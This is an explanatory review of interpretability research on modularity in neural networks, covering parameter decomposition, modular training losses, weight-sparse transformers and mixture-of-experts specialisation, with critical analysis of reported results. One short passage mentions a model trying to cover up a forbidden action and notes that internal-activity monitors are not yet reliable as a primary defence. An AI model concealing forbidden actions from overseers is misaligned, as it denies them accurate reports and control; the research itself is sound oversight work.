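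Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Many of the pieces had roles that people could describe. For example, two work together to detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is". Several were spread across attention heads, the standard units that move information between words, so studying one head at a time would have revealed only fragments of them. In a proof of concept, the researchers also used their understanding of the pieces to edit by hand the part of the model involved in predicting emotions, and the edits had predictable effects. This is closer to debugging than most interpretability experiments are, because it tests an explanation by making a change.

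The method does not require naming functions before the search, but someone or something still has to name the pieces afterwards. The pieces are also much smaller than "what" and "where". Grouping them into larger parts takes a further step that Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used, because the small pieces were usually readable on their own. The model is tiny by current standards, and a different set of pieces might pass the same tests. The method also assumes that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on any one input. If it used all of them on every input, there would be no separate parts to find.

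### Reading activity without dividing the network

Some of the largest research groups no longer have fully dividing networks into parts as their main aim. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team described its move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. A year later, Lindsey (2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic's team had aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how the components interact. This has proved difficult, and the team now favours work that can improve safety within about 18 months.

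Part of the reason is that investigators need answers about particular incidents, such as why a model tried to cover up a forbidden action. Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their written output is less useful as evidence. Translating a model's internal activity into text is proving easier than dividing the network into modules. The text describes what the activity represents at a given moment, and an investigator doesn't need to know the boundaries between modules to get it.

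Such a description could help explain an error, but it does not identify the weights that caused the error or keep a repair from affecting the rest of the network, as people expect modules to do. It can also be wrong, so it needs testing like any other interpretation. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on these tools, although Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

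## Does training for separation make a network easier to inspect?

Ordinary training rewards only correct answers, so any separate parts it produces are a by-product. Researchers have also tried rewarding separation itself. An early example, brain-inspired modular training (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, *Seeing is Believing*, 2023), gives every unit a position in space and penalizes long connections, so units that work together tend to end up near each other. Later methods reward separate wiring directly, make modules compete for inputs, add noise, assign data to parts of the network by hand, or remove most of the connections.

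### A reward for separate clusters

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, divide the units on each side of a layer of weights into k clusters. Their measure, clusterability, is the share of squared weight that stays inside the clusters:

C = (sum of w² inside clusters) / (sum of all w²)

If the clusters are equal in size and the weights have nothing to do with them, C is about 1/k. Ordinary networks score little better. When an algorithm searched an image classifier for two clusters, the best it found scored 0.6, compared with 0.5 by chance. The results were similar for Pythia-70m, a small language model, and there the searches for four or eight clusters did no better than chance:

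| Number of clusters | Chance | Before training for clusters | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

To train for separation, they replace the usual error E with

E − λC

where λ sets how much separation matters. Two passes through the training data were enough to bring nearly all of Pythia's squared weight inside the clusters. In another experiment, a one-layer transformer (the standard design for language models) learned to add numbers on a clock face. It solved the task completely with a clusterability of 1.

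This loss does not specify what any cluster should do, and the clusters are arbitrary groups of units. With four clusters, the first quarter of the units form one cluster, the next quarter form another, and so on. Golechha and colleagues tried starting from clusters found by an algorithm, but the small initial advantage disappeared during training. Arbitrary grouping should do little harm in a network trained from scratch, because hidden units with random starting weights are interchangeable. But in an already trained language model, units have roles, and an arbitrary boundary may separate units that work together.

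C can also be high when many small connections run between clusters. If a layer has 100 connections of weight 1 inside its clusters and 100 of weight 0.1 between them, C is 0.99. Yet the connections between clusters make up 9% of the total weight, and later layers can amplify the weak signals they carry.

### Smaller circuits without more specialization

In the February 2025 version of their paper, Golechha and colleagues concluded that clusters specialize and make a network more interpretable. They tested a classifier for ten kinds of object with only one cluster on at a time, then with only one cluster off at a time. One cluster was sufficient and necessary for recognizing deer, and another for recognizing trucks.

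These tests did not include a comparison with groups of units in an ordinary network. Units differ in how useful they are for each class, so almost any group will matter more for some classes than for others. A later version, retitled *Studying Cross-Cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, concludes instead that the clustered networks were no more specialized than ordinary ones.

In the experiment on GPT-2, an early language model, training for separation produced a result that could be mistaken for specialization. For each piece of text that the full model predicted correctly, the experimenters tested each of four clusters with the other three turned off and counted how many failed. All four failed on about 30% of the texts in the ordinary model but on only about 1% in the clustered one. The paper's main text treats this count as the number of clusters that a prediction needs, so a low count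 looks like specialization. But according to an appendix, a count of one means that three of the four clusters could each make the prediction alone. On that reading, training made the clusters more interchangeable, which is nearly the opposite of specialization.

The other main result remained from one version to the next. For each class, the experimenters removed connections that didn't affect recognition of that class until only a small circuit was left. On the photographs, the ordinary network's circuits were on average 61% larger than the clustered network's, with differences ranging from 33% to 90%. On handwritten digits, the average difference was about 38%.

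Smaller circuits contain less to inspect, but some of the reduction in size follows directly from the method. A layer fully split into four equal clusters can use only a quarter of its connections, so circuits have fewer connections available whether or not the clusters are meaningful. The small transformer trained with clustering also appeared to add numbers by the same method that other researchers had already worked out in an ordinary network, so the experiment does not show that clusters would have helped anyone discover that method.

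Golechha and colleagues also argue that clusters leave less room for overlapping features. A standard mathematical result guarantees that n units can hold at least about exp(ε²n/8) nearly independent directions, where ε is the tolerated distortion. With ε = 0.5, this is about 8.9 million directions for 512 units, but only about 220 in total for four separate groups of 128. The comparison is rough because both figures are minimums. Less room for features also means the network can represent less, which matters more on harder tasks than these.

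### When modules specialize

In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) studied what sub-networks need, besides nearly separate wiring, to divide the work between them. They reused their two-digit task, this time with 25 units in each sub-network.

For two equal clusters, C − ½ is roughly comparable to Q, Béna and Goodman's measure of structural modularity. On that scale, even the clustered version of Pythia, at about 0.48, is below the 0.49 at which specialization began to rise in their earlier experiments. The two measures treat weights differently and the thresholds come from a toy task, but nearly separate wiring may still let a lot of information pass between clusters.

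Three other conditions affected specialization:

- **The inputs.** If the two digits were usually the same, the sub-networks did not specialize, because recognizing one digit gave away the other. They specialized more when each received letters from a different set.
- **The resources.** Specialization was strongest when the sub-networks were small and had few connections between them. If both received both digits, they specialized only when neither was large enough to recognize the two digits alone.
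- **The outputs.** Sub-networks with a shared output layer specialized more than those that competed to give the answer. In the competing version, one sub-network often made all the decisions while the other supplied context. That is also a division of labour, but the measures were not designed to detect it.

The networks specialized most when they had barely enough capacity, but their accuracy rose as they gained connections. Adding capacity is the usual way to improve a network, and it makes specialization unnecessary, so an engineer who wants readable modules may have to give up some accuracy.

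A module's role can also change while the network is running. When many connections joined the two sub-networks, specialization dropped as soon as they began to exchange signals. If one digit appeared before the other, both sub-networks first represented that digit, and the second switched when its own digit appeared. A label for a module's role based on a single moment could therefore be wrong a few steps later.

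### Making modules compete for inputs

The method in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* controls which module handles each input and doesn't constrain the weights. It divides a layer into blocks of units and chooses between them by how strongly each block responds, without a separate gate. The block with the strongest response stays on and the others output zero, both in training and in use.

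The method converts the strengths of the blocks' responses to an input x into probabilities q(x), then adds two terms to the loss:

average of H(q(x)) − H(average of q(x))

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Reducing the first term makes the choice of module decisive for each input, and increasing the second spreads the inputs across the modules. With two modules and entropy in bits, the possibilities include:

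| What happens | Average entropy per input | Entropy of overall use | Added loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both modules respond equally to every input | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One module wins every input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each module clearly wins half of the inputs | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Only the last pattern lowers the loss. The middle row shows the same collapse that can happen to a gate. Neither term uses class labels, so any match between modules and classes must come from the rest of the training.

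The experimenters trained image classifiers on 100 kinds of object and divided one layer into four modules. Mutual information between an image's class and its strongest module was 0.649 nats in a network trained with competition, 0.049 in one trained with the clusterability loss and 0.036 in an ordinary network. The maximum for four modules is 1.39. Competition lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, from 58.8% to 57.8%. Similar objects shared a module about three times as often as expected by chance.

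Mutual information shows which module responds most to a class, but it doesn't show whether recognizing the class depends on that module. To test this, the experimenters assigned each class to the module that responded to it most often, then removed the modules one at a time. This table gives the resulting falls in accuracy, in percentage points, when they divided two layers:

| Layer | Network | Fall on the module's own classes | Fall on other classes | Gap | Classes assigned to the largest module |
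| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second | Competition | 22.38 | 11.39 | 10.99 | 28 |
| Second | Clustered | 37.40 | 15.50 | 21.90 | 69 |
| Second | Ordinary | 32.22 | 21.64 | 10.58 | 39 |
| Third | Competition | 27.32 | 9.17 | 18.15 | 28 |
| Third | Clustered | 24.48 | 10.59 | 13.89 | 86 |
| Third | Ordinary | 19.90 | 13.13 | 6.77 | 45 |

In the second layer, competition produced almost the same gap as arbitrary blocks of units in an ordinary network, and only half the gap of the clustered network. Competition looks better if we compare ratios. With competition, removing a module hurt its own classes about twice as much as the others, compared with 1.5 times in the ordinary network and 2.4 times in the clustered network. But one of the clustered network's modules had 69 of the 100 classes, so tracing an error to that module would narrow the search very little.

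The third layer gives the best evidence for the method, because the gap there was the largest of the three networks and the classes were evenly divided. But in a network of this design, mutual information between modules and classes was higher in the second layer (0.615) than in the third (0.307), even though removing a module had a less specific effect in the second. Mutual information is therefore a poor substitute for ablation. The ablation results come from a single training run, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

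Even in the third layer, removing a module lowered accuracy on other classes by nine points. An engineer who retrained the module that handles dogs would also have to check the network's accuracy on vehicles.

The paper also describes a version that was trained with the two terms but kept every module on. Its modules also matched classes, but they had learned to rely on each other and worked poorly alone. An engineer who wants to study or replace modules separately needs training that makes each one work without the others.

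### Noise that favours separate wiring

Clusterability and competition both require someone to choose the number of modules. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, found that a suitable kind of noise can produce the right number without anyone specifying it. Their network had four inputs and four outputs, and each output was a different function of one input. Neighbouring layers were fully connected, so the network could mix the four signals and separate them again later.

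During training, each unit's activity h received random noise with variance proportional to |h|^α. When α was 0, every unit got the same amount of noise, and the signals stayed mixed. When α was 1 or 2, more active units got more noise, and the wiring separated into four blocks.

The reason is the error that noise adds. Noise of typical size σ|h|^(α/2) passing through a weight w adds about σ²w²|h|^α to the squared error. When α = 0, this term is an ordinary penalty on large weights, which is the same for mixed and separate signals. When α = 2, it also penalizes activity, and mixing requires more activity in networks whose units cannot go far below zero.

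Suppose two units pass the signals a and b to two outputs, and each signal is spread evenly between −1 and 1. If activity cannot be negative, a unit that carries only a has to add a constant of 1, so its average squared activity is 1/3 + 1 = 4/3. A unit that carries the mixture (a + b)/√2 has to add √2, so its average squared activity is 1/3 + 2 = 7/3. The outgoing weights have the same total square in both designs, so mixing raises the total penalty from 8/3 to 14/3. Units whose activity can be negative need no constant, so the penalty is 2/3 in both designs. This fits the experiments, where the same noise did not separate a linear network.

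Qian and colleagues got the same separation without noise by adding the sum of w²h² to the loss. Their analysis also bears on why dropout makes ordinary networks more clustered. Lange and colleagues had attributed this to near-copies of units within clusters, but the analysis suggests another reason. Switching off a unit at random changes its output by h, so dropout behaves like noise with α = 2. On Qian and colleagues' task, it produced separate blocks. Dropout could encourage both near-copies and separate blocks, since spare copies and separate signals each limit the damage from noise.

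Someone reading the resulting connections could see how many parts the task had and where they met, which is much more than arbitrary clusters reveal. When the task required combining two of the inputs before applying the functions, the network combined them in its first layer and kept four separate paths after that. When it required combining two of the results, the network did so only in the last layer.

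But Qian and colleagues built these tasks out of independent functions, and finding the division took a lot of data. To learn that an output does not depend on a particular input, the network needs examples that are close together and differ in that input. If it needs to divide each input's range into five intervals, it must cover 25 combinations for two inputs, 625 for four and about 9.8 million for ten. The amount of data needed in their experiments also grew exponentially. A designer who already knew the division could avoid this problem by training a small network on each input separately. So noise can reveal a division that nobody specified, but the amount of data needed rises quickly with the number of parts.

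### Assigning data by hand

Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, starts from a division that people supply. They decide which parts of the network should learn from which examples, and the usual training step becomes

Δw = −η m ∂E/∂w

where m is 1 if the weight should learn from the current example and 0 if it should not. In the "what" and "where" network, a designer could let half the hidden units learn only from errors about shape and the other half only from errors about position. Each incoming weight would then get one correction instead of two that may conflict. Golechha and colleagues note that one of the method's stated benefits is that a user can later remove a particular ability.

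Unlike arbitrary clusters, the resulting parts have labels, but each label describes the examples the part learned from, which may not match what it does. All the units can still be active on every example. The "where" outputs could learn to use signals from the "shape" half unless the designer also restricts the connections between them, so engineers would still need ablation to test whether removing one half leaves performance on the other task intact. The method also requires someone to sort the examples in advance, which is feasible for isolating one known topic but much harder if nobody knows what the subproblems are.

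### Small circuits without modules

Another approach removes most of a network's connections instead of dividing it into modules. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each layer to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each unit then has only a few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many units.

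The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task with every unit outside the circuit frozen at its average activity. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit and leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

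One circuit selects a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of text. It has 12 nodes and nine connections. An early layer contains one unit that detects an opening quotation mark of either kind and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first unit's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's signal to the end of the text, where that signal determines the closing mark.

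Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text and treats a high average as a sign that one list is inside another. The same number of brackets therefore gives a weaker signal in a longer list. Two open brackets in ten symbols give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from one open bracket in ten. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did, as did dense models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence than a convincing description, because the researchers used the circuit to find an error they had not seen before.

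These examples show the method at its best, because Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that seemed simple. Each took a researcher about a day to understand. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model. The circuit uses nine of these, so the components may also do other things. The channels that count brackets have 283 such connections. As with masks, someone has to choose a task before looking for its circuit.

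Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined single weights, so they did not have to choose tasks. They removed a weight, found the text where predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters, such as near "called" or "shouted". They then tested the rule on new text by measuring how much removing the weight everywhere raised the prediction error. A rule passes only if restoring the weight just where the rule applies undoes at least 75% of that increase, and restoring it just in the remaining text undoes at most 25%. For example, if the increase is ten units, and it falls to two in the first case and nine in the second, the rule meets both thresholds, with 80% and 10%. A rule also fails if it applies to more than half of the text.

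In two sparse models, 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights reliably passed, compared with 1.5% in a dense model with the same design as the second sparse one and 0.4% in Pythia-70m. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed. Sparsity therefore makes single weights easier to describe, but most still have no reliable short description. A rule for when a weight matters also does not explain what the weight does.

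According to Gao and colleagues, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Making a model of a given size sparser produces smaller circuits but worse predictions. Increasing the model's size improves both, but the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect sparse models to match the most capable dense ones.

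Researchers have also tried to explain a dense model with a sparse one by training the two together, with "bridges" that translate between their activity at each layer. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark rather than a double one. A similar change to a signal for whether a line should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

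## Are the experts in large language models readable parts?

Many current language models contain mixtures of experts, which their designers chose for efficiency. The model uses only a small share of its weights on each piece of text, so it can store more without needing much more computation. Researchers disagree about whether the experts are also parts that a person can interpret.

### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

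A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. In each layer of a dense transformer, an attention step moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces this feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts.

Like the gates in smaller mixtures of experts, the router scores every expert. Each score is a weighted sum of the numbers that represent the token. But the layer runs only the few experts with the highest scores and adds up their weighted outputs. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers of 128 experts each and runs eight experts per layer for each token.

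The router chooses experts separately for each token at each layer, so no expert handles a whole question. The experts also work in groups, and there are about 1.4 trillion ways to choose eight experts from 128. Studying one expert at a time may therefore miss what a group does together.

### Why balancing can mix subjects

Engineers penalize uneven use of the experts to prevent collapse. In a large model, uneven use also slows computation, because engineers usually spread the experts over many processors. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, give the usual penalty:

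L = N Σ fᵢPᵢ

N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router assigns to that expert. If each token goes to one expert, the penalty is 1 when all experts get equal use and N when one expert gets everything.

The effect depends on which tokens the penalty covers. Suppose there are two experts and two equally long texts, a computer program and a poem. The router confidently sends the program to one expert and the poem to the other. Over both texts together, the penalty is 2 × (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = 1, the value for equal use. But if engineers compute it separately for each text, it is 2 × (1 × 1 + 0 × 0) = 2, and training pushes the router to split each text between the experts.

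Qiu and colleagues found that most open-source training software computes the penalty on small batches of only a handful of texts. When they used much larger batches, some experts clearly specialized in mathematics or code. In a model with 3.4 billion weights, the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 41.6% to 43.5%. Computing the penalty on a small random sample of tokens from the large batch worked almost as well (43.4%), so the variety of the text mattered more than the amount. Experts can therefore specialize under a balancing penalty if it is computed across many texts.

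Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, suggest another reason for mixed experts, one that better balancing would not remove. There are far more narrow topics than experts, so each expert has to serve several. Two topics that rarely occur together can share an expert with little interference, while closely related topics are more likely to interfere with each other. If so, training favours experts that combine unrelated topics.

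### Subjects, words or operations?

Some researchers report that experts specialize in broad subjects such as biology or code. Others find that experts respond mainly to particular tokens or to grammar. The developers of Mixtral, a model with eight experts per layer, saw no obvious pattern in how it assigned topics to experts. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues that routing follows the geometry of the model's internal representations, which need not match subjects. Since the router computes weighted sums, it tends to send tokens with similar representations to the same experts, whether or not a person would see the similarity.

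The answer may also differ between layers. *DBES* (2026), a benchmark for expert specialization, reports almost none in the first layers of the models it covers. In DeepSeek-R1, subjects use increasingly different experts in later layers. In Qwen3-235B, most subjects use similar experts again in the last layer, although medicine still uses different ones.

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) conclude that experts perform narrow operations, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. They first compared individual units in six mixture-of-experts models and six dense ones, using 58 concepts such as "is a verb" or "is part of a fraction". For each concept, they picked the k units whose average activity differed most between tokens with and without the concept, then trained a simple classifier to detect the concept from those units alone. If one unit is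 enough, that unit is largely devoted to the concept.

A single unit in an expert often did nearly as well as many units, while dense networks usually needed more than one. The difference grew as models used a smaller share of their experts for each token. Mixtral, which uses a quarter of its experts, did worse than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses a sixteenth. OLMoE, a mixture that uses about one billion weights per token, did better than a dense relative that uses seven billion.

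But the comparison favours mixtures of experts. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues used the best layer and, in the mixtures, also the best expert. That gave them about 1,050,000 units to choose from in OLMoE and 350,000 in its dense relative. They also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, so routing had already separated some of the tokens with the concept from those without it. This filtering can leave very few tokens without the concept. If 95% of the remaining tokens have it, a classifier that labels every token positive gets an F1 score of 0.97.

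Even if every unit in an expert detects only one concept, the expert may not have a single function. Each OLMoE expert has 1,024 units, which could detect 1,024 unrelated concepts. Herbst and colleagues expect the router to prevent this by sending each expert a coherent family of inputs. Their case for readable experts therefore depends on labelling whole experts.

### What the labels predict

To label an expert, Herbst and colleagues found the texts where it contributed most to its layer's output. They gave 20 of these to a language model, along with the tokens that the expert made more likely, and asked for a one-sentence description. They then used the model again to judge whether new texts fitted the description. Half of the new texts were ones where the expert was most active, and half were ones where other experts were most active. Most labels had F1 scores above 0.8.

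That score is less impressive than it looks, because answering yes every time would score 0.67. Lasy and colleagues tried the same labelling method on a harder test, with 15 texts where the expert was active and 85 where it was not. The active texts included both ordinary and extreme examples, and a match on a single word did not count. The labels scored 0.38 for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and 0.31 for OLMoE, compared with 0.26 for always answering yes.

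The different mix of texts explains some of the drop. A label that is right for 80% of active texts and 80% of inactive ones would score 0.80 on the first test and 0.55 on the second. The actual scores are lower still, which suggests that the labels describe what experts do when they are most active and miss much of what they do otherwise. One expert was labeled as predicting verbs of achievement. The expert was active on every text the label picked out, but the label missed nine out of ten active texts because the expert also predicted ordinary verbs such as "pull" and "call".

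Herbst and colleagues also tested labels by writing new sentences from them. For example, a label might imply that an expert becomes active at "the" in the phrase "the elephant in the room" and makes "room" more likely. They tried 20 sentences for each of 30 OLMoE experts and measured how much each expert in the layer directly raised the score of the target word. In most cases, the labelled expert was the largest contributor or among the top eight.

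Being in the top eight is a weak result. OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer and the rest contribute nothing, so any expert that runs and helps at all is in the top eight. On sentences written for other experts, the labelled expert did not run in 80% of cases, while an expert chosen at random would not run on 87.5% of tokens. The contrast between the two sets of sentences is the useful evidence, because it shows that the labels help predict when an expert runs.

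Herbst and colleagues call this "causal attribution", but they did not remove any experts. An expert may contribute to a word that the model would have predicted without it, or affect the answer indirectly through later layers. The test therefore does not show whether a person could use an expert's label to predict the effect of removing that expert. Herbst and colleagues recommend checking labels with ablation.

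### Which expert produces which feature?

In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started from features that a model represents and asked which experts produce them. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of a few entries, called latents, from a large dictionary. The dictionaries had 2²⁰ latents, or about a million, and covered the outputs of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B.

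An active latent takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the layer's output. Because that output is itself a weighted sum of the experts' outputs, the latent's activity splits exactly into contributions from each expert:

fᵢ = Σ gⱼ(wᵢ · uⱼ) + bᵢ

Here gⱼ is the router's weight for expert j, uⱼ is that expert's output, wᵢ contains the latent's weights, and bᵢ is a constant. Zhuo and colleagues calculated each expert's share of the positive contributions and averaged these shares over a large body of text. They defined an expert as dominating a latent if its average share is at least 20%.

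Across the three layers, 57% to 62% of the latents had exactly one dominator. The router's weights only partly explain this concentration. In the middle layer, the largest of the router's eight weights averaged 0.23, while the largest contribution to a latent averaged 0.51.

But a latent's only dominator may not produce most of its activity. If one expert contributes 25% and five others contribute 15% each, the first is the only dominator, though the others together produce 75% of the activity. The shares also leave out negative contributions, so they do not show which experts reduce a latent's activity. A dictionary this large may also split one feature into several latents, some of which may belong to single experts only because of the split.

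The figure also doesn't show that each expert has one job. In the middle layer, an expert dominated about 9,200 latents on average. To find out what each expert's latents had in common, Zhuo and colleagues had a language model describe a sample of up to 2,000 of them. Some experts had a clear theme. For one, 87% of the descriptions concerned Java programming, compared with 2% for other experts' latents. Another expert combined algorithms with exercise and health. Someone who labelled it "algorithms" and removed it might unintentionally change the model's fitness advice.

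Lasy and colleagues found that experts commonly mix several themes. For each expert, they took the 20 latents that best predicted when the router would choose it and sorted their descriptions into about 50 themes. An expert with a single purpose would cover one theme, and 20 latents chosen at random would cover 16.6 on average. The experts covered an average of 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. One expert responded to both instructions in the C programming language and "spices and herbs".

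These counts do not show how evenly an expert's latents are spread across themes. An expert with ten latents on one topic and one on each of ten other topics would also cover 11 groups. The two studies also measured different things in different models. Lasy and colleagues looked at what makes the router choose an expert, while Zhuo and colleagues looked at what the expert adds once chosen. An expert could run on many kinds of text but contribute strongly to only a few.

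Lasy and colleagues produced better descriptions by listing an expert's separate themes instead of looking for a single theme. On the harder test, these descriptions scored 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 for OLMoE. The improvement suggests that people can describe many experts, but only with long lists that are still often wrong.

### Giving experts named roles

Designers can also assign roles in advance. In *Does Role Specialization Matter for Explanation Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts?*, Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026) studied small classifiers that combine different kinds of input, such as a screenshot of an app and a diagram of its layout. One expert is meant to use what only the screenshot shows, and another what only the diagram shows. A "redundancy" expert is meant to use what both show, and a "synergy" expert what can be learned only by combining them. Training encourages these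 roles by replacing one input with noise and checking how each expert's output changes.

The roles do not stop experts from learning overlapping representations. Kim and colleagues therefore added a penalty for pairs of experts whose representations vary together across inputs. To measure whether explanations were faithful, they removed the parts of the input that an explanation ranked as most important, then compared the fall in the model's prediction with the effect of removing random parts. A larger difference means a more faithful explanation. On the app screens, the results were:

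| Named roles | Penalty for overlap | Difference from random removal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | 16.5 |
| Yes | No | 13.2 |
| No | Yes | 17.5 |
| Yes | Yes | 29.1 |

Roles alone did not help. The combination helped most, with almost no change in accuracy, but its result varied a lot between the three training runs (standard deviation 11.4), so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain. The measure tests explanations of the whole model's predictions, not whether each expert does its job.

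In a test on artificial data, the synergy expert, which was designed to combine both inputs, received only 16% of the router's weight on a task that required combining them. An equal share among the four experts would have been 25%. Adding a penalty raised the synergy expert's share to 27%. As with the modules named "find" and "filter", the role a part was designed for was weak evidence of what it did after training.

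### Models built to have readable experts

If experts mix topics because there are too few of them, one remedy is to have many more. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *MONET*, trained language models with 262,144 experts per layer. Storing that many separate networks would take too much memory, so one version of MONET stores 512 first halves and 512 second halves and combines them in every possible way. Leaving out constants, expert (i, j) computes

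Eᵢⱼ(x) = Vⱼσ(Uᵢx)

where x represents the token, Uᵢ is a first half, Vⱼ is a second half and σ is a simple nonlinear function. A second version, which was more accurate, splits the experts lengthwise. Some of the resulting experts look very specific. One responds to "Bay" in the names of places and another to "Bay" in "Bayesian".

Park and colleagues also removed experts from a model trained on code, choosing those that the router used much more for one programming language than for others. Removing the Python experts lowered the score on Python by 30.6 percentage points and the scores on five other languages by 1.1 points on average. Across all six languages, removing a language's experts lowered its own score by 9.1 to 30.6 points and lowered the score on any other language by at most 5.3. This is good evidence that people can predict what removing a group of experts will do.

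The results for school and university subjects were weaker. Removing the chemistry experts lowered the chemistry score by 5.5 points, but removing the law experts lowered the law score by only 0.8. Small models like this one score only about ten points above guessing on these questions, which limits how far their scores can fall.

In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) kept the usual number of experts but trained them to work in groups. During training, the router picks a pool of experts for each document, then chooses each token's experts from that pool. Documents usually stay on one subject, so this encourages groups of experts to specialize without anyone labelling the subjects. They had to balance the load across many documents, because balancing it within a few worked against the shared pools and made training unstable.

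Keeping only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a subject lowered accuracy on that subject by about one percentage point, compared with ten for an ordinary mixture of experts. Keeping only an eighth lowered it by about three points, compared with 15. The selected groups are therefore nearly sufficient for their subjects, but these results do not establish that the groups are necessary, or that removing one would leave accuracy on other subjects unchanged.

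Both designs had a small cost in accuracy compared with ordinary models trained on the same amount of data. These are the average scores of the largest MONET model, which has 4.1 billion weights, against a dense model with 3.8 billion, and of EMO against an ordinary mixture of the same size:

| Design | Tests | Score | Ordinary model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MONET | Eight tests, no worked examples | 51.1 | 52.0 |
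| MONET | The same, with five worked examples | 55.0 | 56.7 |
| EMO | Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.1 | 63.9 |
| EMO | Five tests with written answers | 57.9 | 59.7 |
| EMO | General knowledge (MMLU) | 42.8 | 42.4 |
| EMO | School mathematics | 12.0 | 13.9 |

*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes a third design, which keeps most units inside each expert inactive and favours experts with the fewest active units. It predicted text better than GPT-2, but GPT-2 dates from 2019. All these models are small by current standards, so it is unknown how much predictive accuracy the designs would lose at the scale of the strongest models.

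### Tracing an error to an expert

The router's choices provide an exact record of which experts ran, which a dense network does not have. But many of the experts in that record could have caused a given error. Qwen3-30B-A3B runs 8 experts in each of 48 layers, which makes 384 for each token and 38,400 expert runs for a 100-token answer. An expert that did not run on the wrong token may still have caused the error by affecting an earlier token, since attention carries information forward. The error may also come from the attention steps, which have no experts.

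Removing the suspected experts one at a time would narrow the list. But if the router replaces a missing expert with its next choice, the test measures the difference between two experts rather than the effect of losing one. Testing single experts could also miss a fault that several share.

Removing groups of experts has worked better. Lasy and colleagues describe earlier research in which switching off a small set of experts reliably changed whether a model refused unsafe requests. They point out that this shows the experts take part in refusing but doesn't rule out that they do other things too.

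Repairing one expert without affecting others would be especially hard in MONET. In the version built from first and second halves, each expert shares its first half with 511 others and its second half with another 511. An engineer can switch off one expert without changing the rest, but correcting the weights in both of its halves would alter 1,022 other experts.

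## When a system of parts fails, can the faulty part be found and replaced?

Most modules inside neural networks pass each other long lists of numbers, which people can't check. Some systems consist of separate networks that pass words instead, so a person can read what each part produced and correct it. These systems should be the easiest to debug.

### Correcting one component at a time

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) studies a system that captions photographs. Its three components were trained separately. A visual detector lists words for the objects and activities in the photograph, with a score for each word. A language model, which has no access to the photograph, turns these words into 500 likely captions. A reranker then compares the captions with the photograph and picks one.

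Online workers corrected one component's output by hand, and the rest of the system ran on the corrected version. This simulates a better component without anyone having to build it. For the detector, workers added missing words and removed wrong ones. For the language model, they removed captions that were ungrammatical or made no sense. For the reranker, they chose the best of its ten top captions. Other workers then rated the final captions for 1,000 photographs:

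| Corrected component | Satisfactory captions | Quality of the language (1–5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57.8% | 4.51 |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 4.43 |
| Language model | 59.3% | 4.63 |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 4.63 |
| All three | 86.9% | 4.66 |

The system's designers expected that improving the detector would help most, but correcting the reranker helped more. The language model produced many bad sentences, and workers rejected a quarter of the captions the system ranked first. But removing the bad sentences raised the share of satisfactory captions by only 1.5 percentage points, because most captions with language mistakes also had other problems.

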